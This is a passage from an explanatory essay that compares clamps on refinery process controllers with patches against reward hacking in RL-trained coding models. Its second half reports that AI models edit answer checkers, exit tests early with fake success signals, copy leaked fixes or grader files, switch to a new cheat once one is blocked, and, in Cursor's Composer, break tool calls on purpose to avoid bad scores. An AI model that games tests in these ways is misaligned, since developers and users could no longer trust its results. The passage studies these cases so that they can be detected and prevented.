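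Boder says the better school depends on the site and its operators. Locking the limits doesn't add a constraint the controller is missing, so the operator's only remedy is to switch the controller off. That helps only if an engineer then finds out why the operator did so and adds the constraint.

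## What plants do instead of adding another clamp

Once engineers know why operators keep clamping a controller, they can often fix the problem without a better clamp. They can change what the optimizer calculates, let people see the effect of a limit before setting it, or protect the plant regardless of what the optimizer does.

### Limiting the quantity of concern

The most direct fix is to make the quantity of concern a controlled variable (CV) with its own limit. The optimizer then has to account for every route that could push the quantity past that limit, including routes nobody has thought of, as long as the model has the right gains for them.

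Qin and Badgwell's (2003) survey of commercial controller vendors describes the plant test usually used to obtain those gains. Engineers step each manipulated variable (MV) 8 to 15 times and record how the CVs respond. The test can last 5 to 15 days, with engineers watching the plant around the clock. Adding one CV may need much less testing than a whole controller, but an operator can add a clamp in seconds.

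Some quantities have only a slow instrument. A purity analyser, for example, may report less often than the controller runs, so the controller relies on its model between readings. When a reading arrives, most of the products in the survey compare it with the prediction and carry the difference forward:

bias = measured value − predicted value

corrected prediction = model prediction + bias

If the model predicted 2.0% impurity and the analyser reads 2.4%, the controller adds 0.4 percentage points to its later predictions until the next reading. If too many readings fail to arrive, it stops controlling that CV.

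A wrong reading is more dangerous when it looks plausible. Most products in the survey, which used data from 1999, could detect a sensor that had failed completely but not one that had drifted within its normal range. Drift matters more when an optimizer is running the plant. Suppose a furnace tube has a limit of 600°C and its thermometer reads 5 degrees low. An operator who keeps the reading near 580 has room for the error, but an optimizer whose objective rewards extra heat will hold the reading at 600, so the metal will be at 605.

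If no instrument measures a quantity, operators have to infer it from other measurements. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides, describes how this inference failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, but no instrument showed the coolant level. The operators thought the valve had closed and the coolant level was too high.

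Even an accurate limit protects only the quantity it covers. The optimizer still finds a new solution within that limit, which may be worse for something else that nobody has modelled.

### Correcting the prices

If the optimizer takes a bad route because a price is wrong, engineers can correct the price. Elnawawi and colleagues point out that a manipulated variable's cost in the linear program (LP) goes out of date when material flows through the plant change. If an outdated cost makes steam look too cheap, the LP will use too much steam, and staff may clamp the steam and then whatever the LP uses instead. With the right cost, the LP would not use the extra steam.

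Prices work less well for protecting something that has no market value, partly because an LP's solution jumps from corner to corner. In the two-heater plant, a charge of less than 2 per unit of stack load would change nothing, while a charge between 2 and 3 would shut heater b off completely. A limit can hold the load at the 12 that the operator wanted, but neither charge can. Some controllers instead use a quadratic program, whose objective includes squared terms. Its best solution can lie between corners, so changing a price can shift the plant gradually.

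A charge can also stop working when other prices change. If the product becomes more valuable, a route that the charge had made slightly unprofitable may become profitable again. Engineers therefore have to keep the charge for harm up to date, along with the prices of feed and fuel. A limit doesn't need this upkeep, because it applies at any level of profit.

### Deciding which limits give way

Each new limit makes it more likely that no solution will satisfy all the limits. Suppose a valve has a hard upper limit of 60% open and a hard rule against moving more than 5 percentage points at a time. An operator running the plant by hand leaves the valve at 70% and switches the controller back on. The controller has to bring the valve down to 60% at once but may only bring it to 65%, so it has no permitted move.

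What happens next depends on the software. MathWorks' *Specify Constraints*, part of the documentation for a widely used control toolbox, says that the toolbox's controller reports an error and leaves every manipulated variable (MV) where it was. If the conflict persists, the controller can stay frozen indefinitely while conditions in the plant change. MathWorks therefore advises engineers to make all limits on measured results soft, meaning that the controller may exceed them but incurs a penalty for doing so.

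The form of that cost matters. Let λ be the extra profit from relaxing a limit by one unit, w the weight of the penalty and s the amount by which the controller exceeds the limit. With a penalty of w × s, the controller respects the limit whenever w is greater than λ. With a penalty of w × s², a very small violation costs almost nothing, so the controller always takes a little. As long as λ stays constant, the most profitable violation is

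s = λ / (2w)

If one extra degree earns $200 an hour and the penalty is $1,000 times the square of the violation, the controller will run 0.1 degrees over the limit. Qin and Badgwell report that commercial controllers typically use the squared form.

Engineers can make the violation small by choosing a large penalty weight. *Constraint and limit feasibility handling in a process control system optimizer*, a patent application by Wojsznis, Blevins and colleagues (2004), sets the penalty per unit of violation well above any economic cost per unit. If the optimizer finds no solution, the method redefines at least one variable's limits, adds a penalty for departing from the new ones and solves again. A variable can also have two ranges, with a modest penalty for leaving the inner one and a larger penalty for leaving the outer one.

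MathWorks recommends a penalty for violating a limit that is 10 to 100 times the usual total of the other terms in the objective, and warns that an excessive penalty leads to inappropriate moves when a violation occurs. Disturbances will push a real plant over some limits anyway, and hardening the limits to prevent this often makes control worse.

Penalties also spread a violation across many limits, including some that should never be violated. Qin and Badgwell describe how this objection led vendors to rank constraints. One product optimizes the highest-ranked controlled variables first, then fixes their predicted paths and optimizes the next group with the remaining degrees of freedom, so it can't sacrifice an important variable to improve a less important one, however profitable that would be.

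Cutler and colleagues object that dropping a constraint makes the controller ignore that variable. On their simulated depropanizer, they instead kept every constraint and gave each a relative importance. Exceeding the limit on the pressure drop across the column by 0.01 psi counts as much as a deviation of 3,000 barrels a day in feed, 0.7°F at the top of the column, 2°F at the bottom or 0.2 psi in the top pressure.

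| Variable | Change after dropping two constraints | Change after spreading the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Feed, barrels a day | +2,500 | −289 |
| Bottom temperature, °F | −4.06 | −0.19 |
| Top temperature, °F | none | +0.07 |
| Top pressure, psi | none | +0.02 |

In the right-hand column, each variable violated its limit by about 9.6% of its stated equivalent, so the controller distributed the violation almost exactly as the engineers had specified. But the controller that dropped constraints was also maximizing profit, while the other was minimizing its moves, so Cutler and colleagues' simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing the violation. They also developed the violation-sharing method at their own firm.

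Ranks determine which limits the controller gives up when it can't satisfy all of them. They don't affect rerouting when the controller can satisfy every limit. This was the case in the two-heater plant, where the optimizer stayed within the clamp but still increased the stack load.

### Charging for movement

An optimizer normally looks for the best operating point under a new limit, however far away that point is. A penalty on movement makes it favour points close to the current one. The penalty has to apply in the controller's first stage, which chooses the targets, because move suppression in the second stage slows the plant's approach to those targets without changing them.

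Cutler and colleagues propose a minimum-movement mode in which a separate optimizer for the wider plant chooses the economic targets. The controller no longer optimizes profit itself. It moves its manipulated variables only as far as needed to stay within its limits and as close as possible to those targets.

This would change the result of the first clamp in the two-heater plant. If the controller minimized the sum of the squared changes in heater b and the feed, it would raise b by 1.5 and cut the feed by 1.5. The stack load would fall from 16.25 to about 15.1, instead of rising to 17. But if the engineers weighted changes in the feed more than four times as heavily as changes in b, the load would rise. Which move counts as smallest depends on these weights, and the engineers may have chosen them without considering the stack.

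Those weights are hard to choose even for ordinary control. Forbes and colleagues plot one simple controller's response to a new set point with movement weights of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each weight produces a distinctly different response. Rejecting the two most aggressive settings still leaves a range from 10 to 1,000, and a large controller has many weights to set.

Limiting movement also has drawbacks. Qin and Badgwell note that an LP's targets can jump between corners because of noise or model errors, and that a penalty on moving the targets reduces this jumping. But the penalty also slows the controller's response to real disturbances. And if the new limit is added to the optimizer above the controller, that optimizer may eventually choose the rerouted operating point as its target, and the controller would still move the plant there, but later.

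### Stopping when a critical measurement fails

If a sensor fails, the controller may no longer have a measurement of the quantity that a limit protects. Several commercial controllers therefore let engineers mark a controlled variable (CV) as critical. According to Qin and Badgwell, two leading products switch off immediately if a critical CV fails. If a noncritical CV fails, both use the model's prediction in place of the measurement, and one of them drops the variable after a set time. A controller screen in the MIT slides has a yes-or-no setting for this, next to the number of bad readings the controller will tolerate (five in the example).

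When a measurement is lost, switching the controller off prevents the optimizer from exploiting the limit that depended on it. Dropping the variable and continuing to run can allow that exploitation, because the controller recalculates without the constraint. Forbes and colleagues warn that large controllers are more likely to make unexpected moves when variables drop out. They suggest splitting some large controllers into smaller ones, which are easier to predict and which staff can turn off separately.

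Qin and Badgwell describe a simulation in which a controller regulated two temperatures and the composition of the flue gas in a catalytic cracker's regenerator. When the oxygen analyser failed, the controller had only the two temperatures left to control, and they responded to its moves in nearly the same way. A supervisory routine detected that the controller could not control both independently and kept only the one with higher priority. With the routine off, the controller made erratic moves.

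Some automatic shutdowns respond to the controller's own plan. One product in the survey turns itself off if its planned moves would end far from the targets its first stage chose. But no shutdown of this kind catches a sensor that drifts within its normal range, because every reading still looks valid.

The plant also needs people who can take over from the controller. *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012) quotes Richard McCormick of Mick Automation, which installs such controllers. McCormick has found that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move each variable when a controller does it for them. McCormick prefers to solve this with training simulators, but most users find them too expensive.

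### Showing the effect before a limit changes

Operators would set fewer harmful clamps if they could see how the optimizer would respond. *Model predictive controller solution analysis process* describes a method they could use to see which variable will compensate for a clamp and when that variable will reach its own limit.

The display matters as much as the calculation. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied how operators used the existing screens, which showed tables of numbers over several pages. They found that the screens did not support monitoring, diagnosis or control well, and designed a replacement. The MIT slides include the replacement's symbols for variables, which can show the operator's limits inside the engineers' hard limits, whether the optimizer is trying to raise or lower the variable, and whether a valve is already fully open or closed.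 The slides also recommend a way to ask what would happen if a setting changed.

Two decades later, Elnawawi and colleagues learned from people in the industry that companies had not adopted this design as widely as expected. Commercial software still had many of the problems it addressed. Their own tool, the dynamic constraint map, gives each variable a row and uses colour to show when it was at a limit. For the feed cut at Parkland in January 2020, they removed every variable whose status had not changed, leaving about 30 of 108. They then checked how these affected each other.

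The map is for explaining what has already happened. Elnawawi and colleagues point out that it doesn't replace the full LP simulation that engineers use to design a controller. The map also leaves out how fast variables respond, and it covers only one controller, so a cause in a neighbouring unit may not show up on it. Plant engineers gave informal feedback on the map, but the researchers did not run a formal usability study.

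A preview can't show an effect that isn't in the model. In the two-heater plant, a simulation would have shown the operator that heater b was about to rise from 5 to 8, but nothing about the stack, so the operator would still have had to connect the two. According to the MIT slides, people may also trust a decision aid too much, and someone has to update its rules whenever the plant changes.

### Reviewing limits that last

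A clamp left in place for months is in effect part of the controller's design, although nobody has reviewed it as such. Chemical plants already review other changes through a procedure called management of change. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule requires this procedure at sites with large quantities of hazardous chemicals. Before changing equipment, technology or operating procedures, a company has to consider the technical reason, the effect on safety, how long the change will last and who must authorize it. According to guidance attached to the rule, temporary changes tend to become permanent unless someone sets a time limit and monitors it.

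Ordinary adjustments within an approved operating range would not normally need this procedure, and operators could not reasonably wait for a committee during an upset. A site could instead let them add a clamp immediately but give it an expiry date. On that date, someone would have to remove the clamp, renew it with a reason, or ask an engineer to change the controller. Each clamp would then last less time, so fewer would be in force at once, and operators could still react quickly.

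Engineers can find candidates for review in the controller's records. Elnawawi and colleagues reproduce a chart, originally by Kozub, of how often each MV is free to move and how often each CV is at a limit. An MV that is almost never free may have a forgotten clamp, or the equipment may be too small. If the equipment is too small, McCormick uses the time spent at the limit to argue for an upgrade, such as a larger fan or more cooling capacity. The upgrade removes the conflict, which a software change can't do.

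Someone also has to be responsible for monitoring the controllers, and Forbes and colleagues find that this responsibility is often vague. They propose that operations staff check daily or weekly, engineers monthly or quarterly, and managers every three to six months, with managers looking mainly at use and financial results. Checking only whether the controller is on would miss most clamps, so the engineers' check matters most here.

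### Keeping a separate safety system

Hazardous plants also have protection that doesn't depend on what the optimizer does. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. If pressure in a vessel passes a set point, for example, the system closes the feed valve regardless of the controller's output. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, calls for them to be separate enough from ordinary control that a control fault doesn't compromise the protection.

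The optimizer may be able to read the safety system's status but must not be able to change its settings or move its valves. Separate sensors also help with drift, since an error in the controller's thermometer doesn't affect the one that triggers the shutdown. Rerouting can still happen, but the safety system limits the damage because the dangerous condition triggers the shutdown, however the plant got there.

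Shutdowns protect only against dangers that somebody identified in advance and gave a measurable threshold. Slow pump wear or a slightly impure product would not normally trigger one. Shutdowns are also expensive, and they may become more frequent if the optimizer runs the plant close to the threshold. McCormick observes that predictive control removes the margin operators would otherwise keep between the plant and its constraints.

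People can also defeat the protection. At Three Mile Island, according to the MIT slides, the automation worked correctly, but the operators overrode an emergency pump because they believed the reactor had too much water. A plant that keeps the optimizer away from the safety system still has to decide who else may override it, and on what evidence.

### Several safeguards around a learned controller

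Google's data centres combine several of these remedies. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picks the actions that should use the least energy while satisfying a list of safety constraints.

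Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the low-confidence ones. It checks the chosen actions against limits that the operators have defined, and the data centre's local control system checks them again against its own limits. If the learned controller violates a safety constraint, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the ordinary rules at any time.

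The local check resembles a separate safety system because it checks the cloud software's actions against a second set of constraints. But Gamble and Gao don't describe separate sensors or valves for it, so a faulty temperature reading might cause errors in both layers.

The designers also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. This restriction is much like a set of clamps, but they chose it deliberately and planned to widen the range later. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%. The controller also found methods that surprised the staff. For example, it used winter conditions to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling, and the staff welcomed the change.

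Later authors have been more cautious about the early results. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier figure of a 40% cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. The published description fits that reading, since the system predicts, optimizes within limits and repeats, much as a refinery controller does.

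The case for RL is clearer in two later trials by DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane Technologies. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at the two sites, a university campus and a mixed-use building. The agent recommended set points to the existing controllers. It first ruled out unsafe actions, then generally chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. If no safe action remained, it handed control back to the building's ordinary rules, whereas a plant controller that finds no solution may freeze or drop a constraint.

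*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 deployment by Zhan and colleagues that saved 14% to 21% of energy in a working data centre. They trained the controller on existing records (offline RL), so it did not have to learn by experimenting on live equipment.

Penalties are a particular problem for systems that learn by experiment. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Cao and colleagues, explains that a system trained with a penalty for overheating has to go through enough unsafe states before it learns to avoid them. A refinery's LP already has a model of the plant, so it can account for a new penalty at its next calculation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes first training a controller to imitate safe operation and then correcting its unsafe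 actions. This produced far fewer temperature violations than penalties did and still saved substantial power.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes a precise rule for such corrections. If the controller chooses an action a outside the safe set, the software replaces it with the safe action a′ that minimizes the distance

‖a′ − a‖

The correction resembles minimum movement, but it measures distance from the action the controller originally chose rather than from the plant's present state. It yields the nearest unblocked action. Whether that action is harmless depends on the safe set, because the formula measures only numerical distance. The proposal therefore adds a second step, which tests candidate controllers in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the data centre, before one of them runs the real equipment. But if the twin leaves out a kind of harm, choosing the best performer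 in it could favour a controller that causes that harm.

A trial alongside the real plant can expose some of those gaps. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a "shadow mode" in which the learned controller receives live data and calculates its actions, but the software only logs them. Operators can compare these actions with the existing controller's without risk to the equipment. They can't see how the plant would have responded, because once the two controllers choose different actions, the live data reflect only the existing controller's choice. The plan therefore continues with a phased introduction, in which the learned controller begins to control the plant.

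## Coding models whose known loopholes were closed one by one

A data centre's controller can train on metered energy use, which is what the operators want to reduce, but no meter can measure whether a computer program does what its user wanted. Developers who train language models to write code therefore use a stand-in, usually automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. When developers notice this, they close the loophole and continue training, much as an operator clamps a variable while the optimizer keeps running.

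### How training rewards a cheat

In each training step of reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes several answers to a problem and software scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning a high reward without completing the intended task. A cheat that scores well gets the same reinforcement as a real solution because training uses only the score.

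Developers often build training tasks by taking a public software project as it stood before someone fixed a bug and asking the model to fix that bug. If a copy of the real fix is still in the files, the model can find it and submit it. In an early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), models exploited leaked solutions in about 12% of all attempts in one environment, but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. Cheating therefore influenced what the models learned far more than its overall frequency suggests. The developers removed the leaks they had identified.

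Unlike a refinery's linear program, RL can reinforce only answers that the model produces, so a model may need many steps to find a substitute for a blocked cheat and may never find one.

### Two loopholes closed and one left open

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) closed loopholes partway through training a coding model and measured how its cheating changed. The model had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on programming contest problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, and the tests had three known loopholes. A program could return an answer that passed any comparison, end the test run early with a success signal, or change the settings the tests ran under.

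The model saw only the problem statement, not the tests or a list of their weaknesses. The researchers kept a complete set of tests out of this training and used it to check whether the programs worked. They counted an answer as cheating if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and below 10% on the complete ones.

At first the model mostly got better at programming. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. From about step 164, the model consistently cheated in at least 25% of its answers, and the rate eventually levelled off near 65%.

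At about step 180, when the model was cheating in 40% of its answers, the researchers copied it and continued training each copy with a different reward. They did not tell the model that anything had changed.

| Reward after step 180 | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the comparison loophole open | 61% of answers used it after 60 steps |
| Only the test-settings loophole open | 54% of answers used it after 60 steps |
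| Only the early-exit loophole open | 49% of answers used it after 60 steps |
| All three loopholes closed | No rate given |
| Complete tests | 6% within 20 steps, then 3% |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the flawed tests again | Back to 25% after 22 more steps |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% |

In each copy of the model with only one loophole left open, that loophole accounted for 85% to 91% of the cheating. Those shares imply that between 54% and 72% of all answers were cheating, compared with a plateau near 65% when every loophole was open. Closing two of the three loopholes therefore changed how the model cheated but did little to reduce how often. Similarly, when heater a was clamped in the two-heater plant, heater b made up the whole shortfall.

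The switch took time, and the researchers could see signs of it beforehand. At intervals they showed the model a fixed collection of programs, including some that cheated, and asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and what would explain a mismatch. Two other language models graded the replies. In the copies with one open loophole, the model got better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began to use the loophole more.

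### Correcting the reward

The copy that trained on the complete tests did much better, with cheating falling from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. The share of its answers that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49%. Using the complete tests is like adding the stack load to the plant's controller as a variable with its own limit. The complete tests remove the benefit of every cheat they can detect, without anyone having to list the cheats.

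When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, though, cheating returned to its sustained level in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model had largely stopped cheating but could still recognize a cheat. It still gave good replies to all three questions for about 73% of the cheating programs, almost the same as before the correction.

That ability is not harmful in itself, and anyone who writes good tests needs it. But it means that correcting the reward doesn't make it safe to use flawed tests in a later stage of training. Similarly, a refinery's optimizer goes back to its old operating point if an operator lifts a clamp and nothing else has changed.

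Random rewards did reduce the ability, from 74% to about 15%, roughly its level before the model learned to cheat. But they don't teach programming either, so they aren't a practical remedy. Beigi and colleagues also tried suppressing the patterns of internal activity that accompanied good replies to the three questions. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while the model's accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. But more answers failed the tests, and the researchers don't present the method as a clean fix.

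For the copy with all three loopholes closed, the paper reports only that 73% of replies were good. It gives no rate of cheating, so readers can't tell whether the model found a fourth loophole that nobody had planned.

Two features of the experiment also made rerouting more likely. The researchers chose the loopholes, so each partly patched copy was certain to have a working substitute, and they added the patches after the model had learned to cheat in 40% of its answers. A developer who closes a loophole early may see a quite different result. The rate of cheating also varied with model size. After the same training with all the loopholes open, a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated in 8% of its answers, compared with 48% for one with 7 billion.

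### A penalty that held

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found a patch that worked while training continued. In their number puzzle, the model has to combine several numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, replace it with an easier one, or change the checker to accept any answer.

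Of eight models that went straight into RL, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained models before RL on about 15,600 examples written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of the examples happened to contain cheating. With this added training, several models that had not cheated before learned to do so during RL, and one with 7 billion parameters cheated in over 96% of its answers in the final evaluation.

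The researchers tested their remedies on that 7-billion-parameter model. One was a penalty p for cheating, which gave these rewards:

- an honest solution: 1
- a successful cheat: 1 − p
- a failed attempt: 0

Penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 all held cheating below 20%, with larger penalties working better. The model's honest performance recovered and kept improving.

The penalty worked even though a successful cheat still earned more than a failure. If an honest attempt has a chance q of succeeding, its expected reward is q, so honesty pays better whenever

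q > 1 − p

For an honest attempt to match the expected reward from cheating, the model needs a 25% chance of solving the puzzle when the penalty is 0.75, and a 75% chance when it is 0.25. When the model cannot solve a puzzle, cheating still earns a higher reward under all three penalties, which may explain some of the remaining cheating.

Rerouting was difficult because the penalty covered changes to files that the model was supposed to leave alone, and every cheat in this environment requires such a change. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a simple comparison of the files before and after would catch all of the cheats, whether the model altered the checker or the puzzle. By contrast, each of Beigi and colleagues' partial patches covered particular loopholes and left another one open.

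The penalty for tampering with files also reduced cheating that involved no tampering, such as hard-coding the expected answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the penalty reduced the share of cheating solutions among those that passed the visible tests from 38% to 15%. On a harder set of problems from LeetCode, the share fell from 14% to 3%. If the model had simply rerouted around the penalty, this kind of cheating should have increased.

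Despite the improvement, the model still cheated more than it had before any of this training, when it cheated on only 3% of its HumanEval solutions. A language model judged which solutions were cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

The researchers also added an instruction to the prompt that forbade the model to change the checker. This reduced cheating faster than the penalties did, but the stricter version of the instruction reduced honest performance to zero, and the milder one left it at around 40%. Anyone who looked only at the rate of cheating would have thought the strict instruction a success, which is the same mistake as judging a refinery's clamps by how steadily the plant runs.

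Removing the cheating examples before the preliminary training gave the best result. The checker was still just as easy to change, but cheating stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles.

### Fewer openings for agents

Developers can also protect the environment an agent works in, without changing the agent. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested this with 13 models released in 2025 or earlier. The agents had tools for running commands and editing files, and their tasks included searching logs, rebuilding damaged data and speeding up programs.

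In one task, an agent running OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for records that met certain conditions, which takes about eight tool calls to do properly. The agent came across a grading-software file that contained the answers and copied them in two calls. When Thaman put such files out of reach, the same agent turned to its next-best option, which was to do the search as asked.

Thaman tried four protective measures separately and then together:

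| Measure | Runs with cheating | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Checks on each step of the work | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Removing access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Grading outside the agent's reach, with strict rules | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The agents completed about as many tasks with all four measures (82.8%) as with none (83.2%). If the measures had worked independently, cheating would have remained in about 1.3% of runs with all four in force. The actual figure was lower, which could mean that some agents switched to another cheat when only one measure was in force. But the difference is within the margin of error. Each measure clearly reduced cheating by itself, and most agents that lost an easy cheat did not look for a harder one.

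The models also had little opportunity to find new loopholes. Thaman tested finished models for up to 15 minutes per task and did not train them further in the protected environment. An agent could search for a loophole during one task, but nothing it found would make it more likely to cheat in the next. The result therefore applies better to deployed agents than to models in training.

Training still affected how often agents cheated in the first place. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through extensive RL, cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so RL may not explain the entire gap.

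Models cheated more when tasks were harder to complete honestly, even though the available cheats stayed the same. The cheating rate rose from 11.8% of runs on standard tasks to 19.6% on hard ones for o3, and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a change too small to be conclusive for a single model. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. Thaman expects this kind of protection to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle cheats, unless test designers keep improving the tests too.

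### Checking that a loophole is closed

A patch that never closed the original loophole can look like one that the model found a way around. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. In the audit, an attacking model tried to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs. It succeeded on 11 tasks (22%), and a stronger attacker succeeded on about 58%.

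To repair a task, one language model wrote new tests meant to reject the wrong solution, and another judged whether they would. Based on those judgments, the version of the audit posted in June 2026 reported that 9 of 11 tasks had been repaired. For a later version, Rajan ran the new tests. Three of the 11 tasks turned out never to have had a loophole that the attacker could exploit. Of the other 8, the judge had declared 7 repaired, but only one was.

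Some of the new tests accepted the wrong solution, as the old ones had. Others rejected the correct solution, which is arguably worse because a model training on them would lose reward for doing the job properly. In a run that checked for this, 65 of the 105 new tests with a clear result rejected the correct solution. Discarding such tests helped, but the judge was still right in only 26 of the 42 cases that Rajan could settle by running them.

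A plant operator can usually see whether a clamp is holding by checking that the reading stays within its limits. To find out whether a new software test works, somebody has to run it on both a correct solution and the cheat it is supposed to catch. Rajan later applied this standard to 324 wrong solutions in a public training set, and the method produced a working test for 290 of them. Each test catches one known wrong solution, so the task may still have other loopholes.

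Thorough repair by people can also leave many loopholes. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours on it and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version, and an attacking model found a loophole in 23 of them, with at most two attempts per task.

Developers can search for loopholes as they prepare a model's training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes an agent assigned to cheat in the training environments. The agent found many ways to cheat that the developers had not seen during training and that their usual clean-up had missed. The developers closed these loopholes and repeated the process until the agent could no longer cheat in any of the environments. This is stronger evidence that the loopholes are closed than a judge's opinion, but it depends on the agent being at least as good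 at finding them as the model that will train there.

### The flaw a model already stumbles on

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that the loopholes that matter most to a developer depend on the model as well as the grader. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some language-model judges accept an answer that contains only a single bracket or a claim to be correct.

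A flaw can affect training only if the model produces the bad answer and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two into a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of answers per training step (256 in these experiments), p is the share of the model's answers that contain the pattern before RL starts, and f is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is thus the expected number of rewarded cheats of that kind per step.

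In one run, the model had two bad habits. It claimed in 2.1% of its answers to have analysed the problem and found the answer correct, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims. It claimed in 0.6% of its answers that a theorem proved the answer, and the judge accepted 90% of those. The exposure was 3.33 for the claim of analysis and 1.35 for the theorem claim. The model learned to exploit the claim of analysis, even though the judge accepted a smaller share of those claims, because it produced them much more often.

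In all 12 of the main runs in which the model learned to cheat, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them. Higher exposure also made cheating start sooner, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps it took.

Lyu and colleagues then simulated patches in four runs by automatically rejecting one pattern in each. In two runs they blocked the pattern that had previously dominated. The model exploited another one instead, and the patch delayed the start of cheating by only 10 or 20 steps. In the other two they blocked a different pattern, the one the judge accepted most often, and the same pattern dominated as before. A developer who ranked flaws by how often they fooled the judge would therefore have patched the wrong one.

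For a model in training, the nearest unblocked strategy is often the one it already produces fairly frequently and gets rewarded for, not necessarily the one most similar to the forbidden behaviour. This may help explain why Beigi and colleagues saw so much rerouting, since RL has many cheats to reinforce when a model cheats in 40% of its answers. It also fits Khalifa and colleagues' result with clean examples, where the model almost never tried the cheat and so never learned it.

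Exposure before training doesn't predict what happens later. Even after one cheat fills most of the model's answers, a second can replace it if the judge accepts the second more often and the model still occasionally produces it. In a repeat of the run with the two bad habits, the claim about a theorem began to spread 20 steps after the claim of analysis did and eventually replaced it. In the original run, the theorem claim had already disappeared from the model's answers, so it could not replace the claim of analysis.

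Cheating took hold only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above average. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group, an accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The weight is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers and about 0.7 when it accepts 65%. A successful cheat on a hard problem therefore has much more influence, because few honest answers earn a reward there. Thaman's agents also cheated more on hard tasks, but they weren't training, so their behavior must have a different explanation.

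All of these results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, working on mathematics, not coding. The researchers also had to plant the bad habits. Only 19 of the original model's almost 175,000 answers contained any of the patterns they were studying, and when they trained it without planting any, it did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. The experiments predict which flaw a model will exploit once several are available, but they provide much less evidence about how a larger model might discover a new one.

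### Composer's broken tool calls and clarifying questions

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described two cases from a model that people were using for real work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how users respond to it. The company turns these responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it against a set of tests. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

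Composer calls tools that read files or run commands. Cursor originally removed any example with an invalid tool call from Composer's training data. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never receive a bad score. This is a bit like a plant controller dropping a variable when its sensor fails and optimizing without it, except that Composer could cause the failure. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples.

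*Maco-RL* describes a similar fix. In one environment, the reward had repeatedly collapsed, partly because invalid tool calls were graded leniently. The developers strengthened the checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt without reward as soon as it included a malformed call. Training stayed stable for the next 100 steps.

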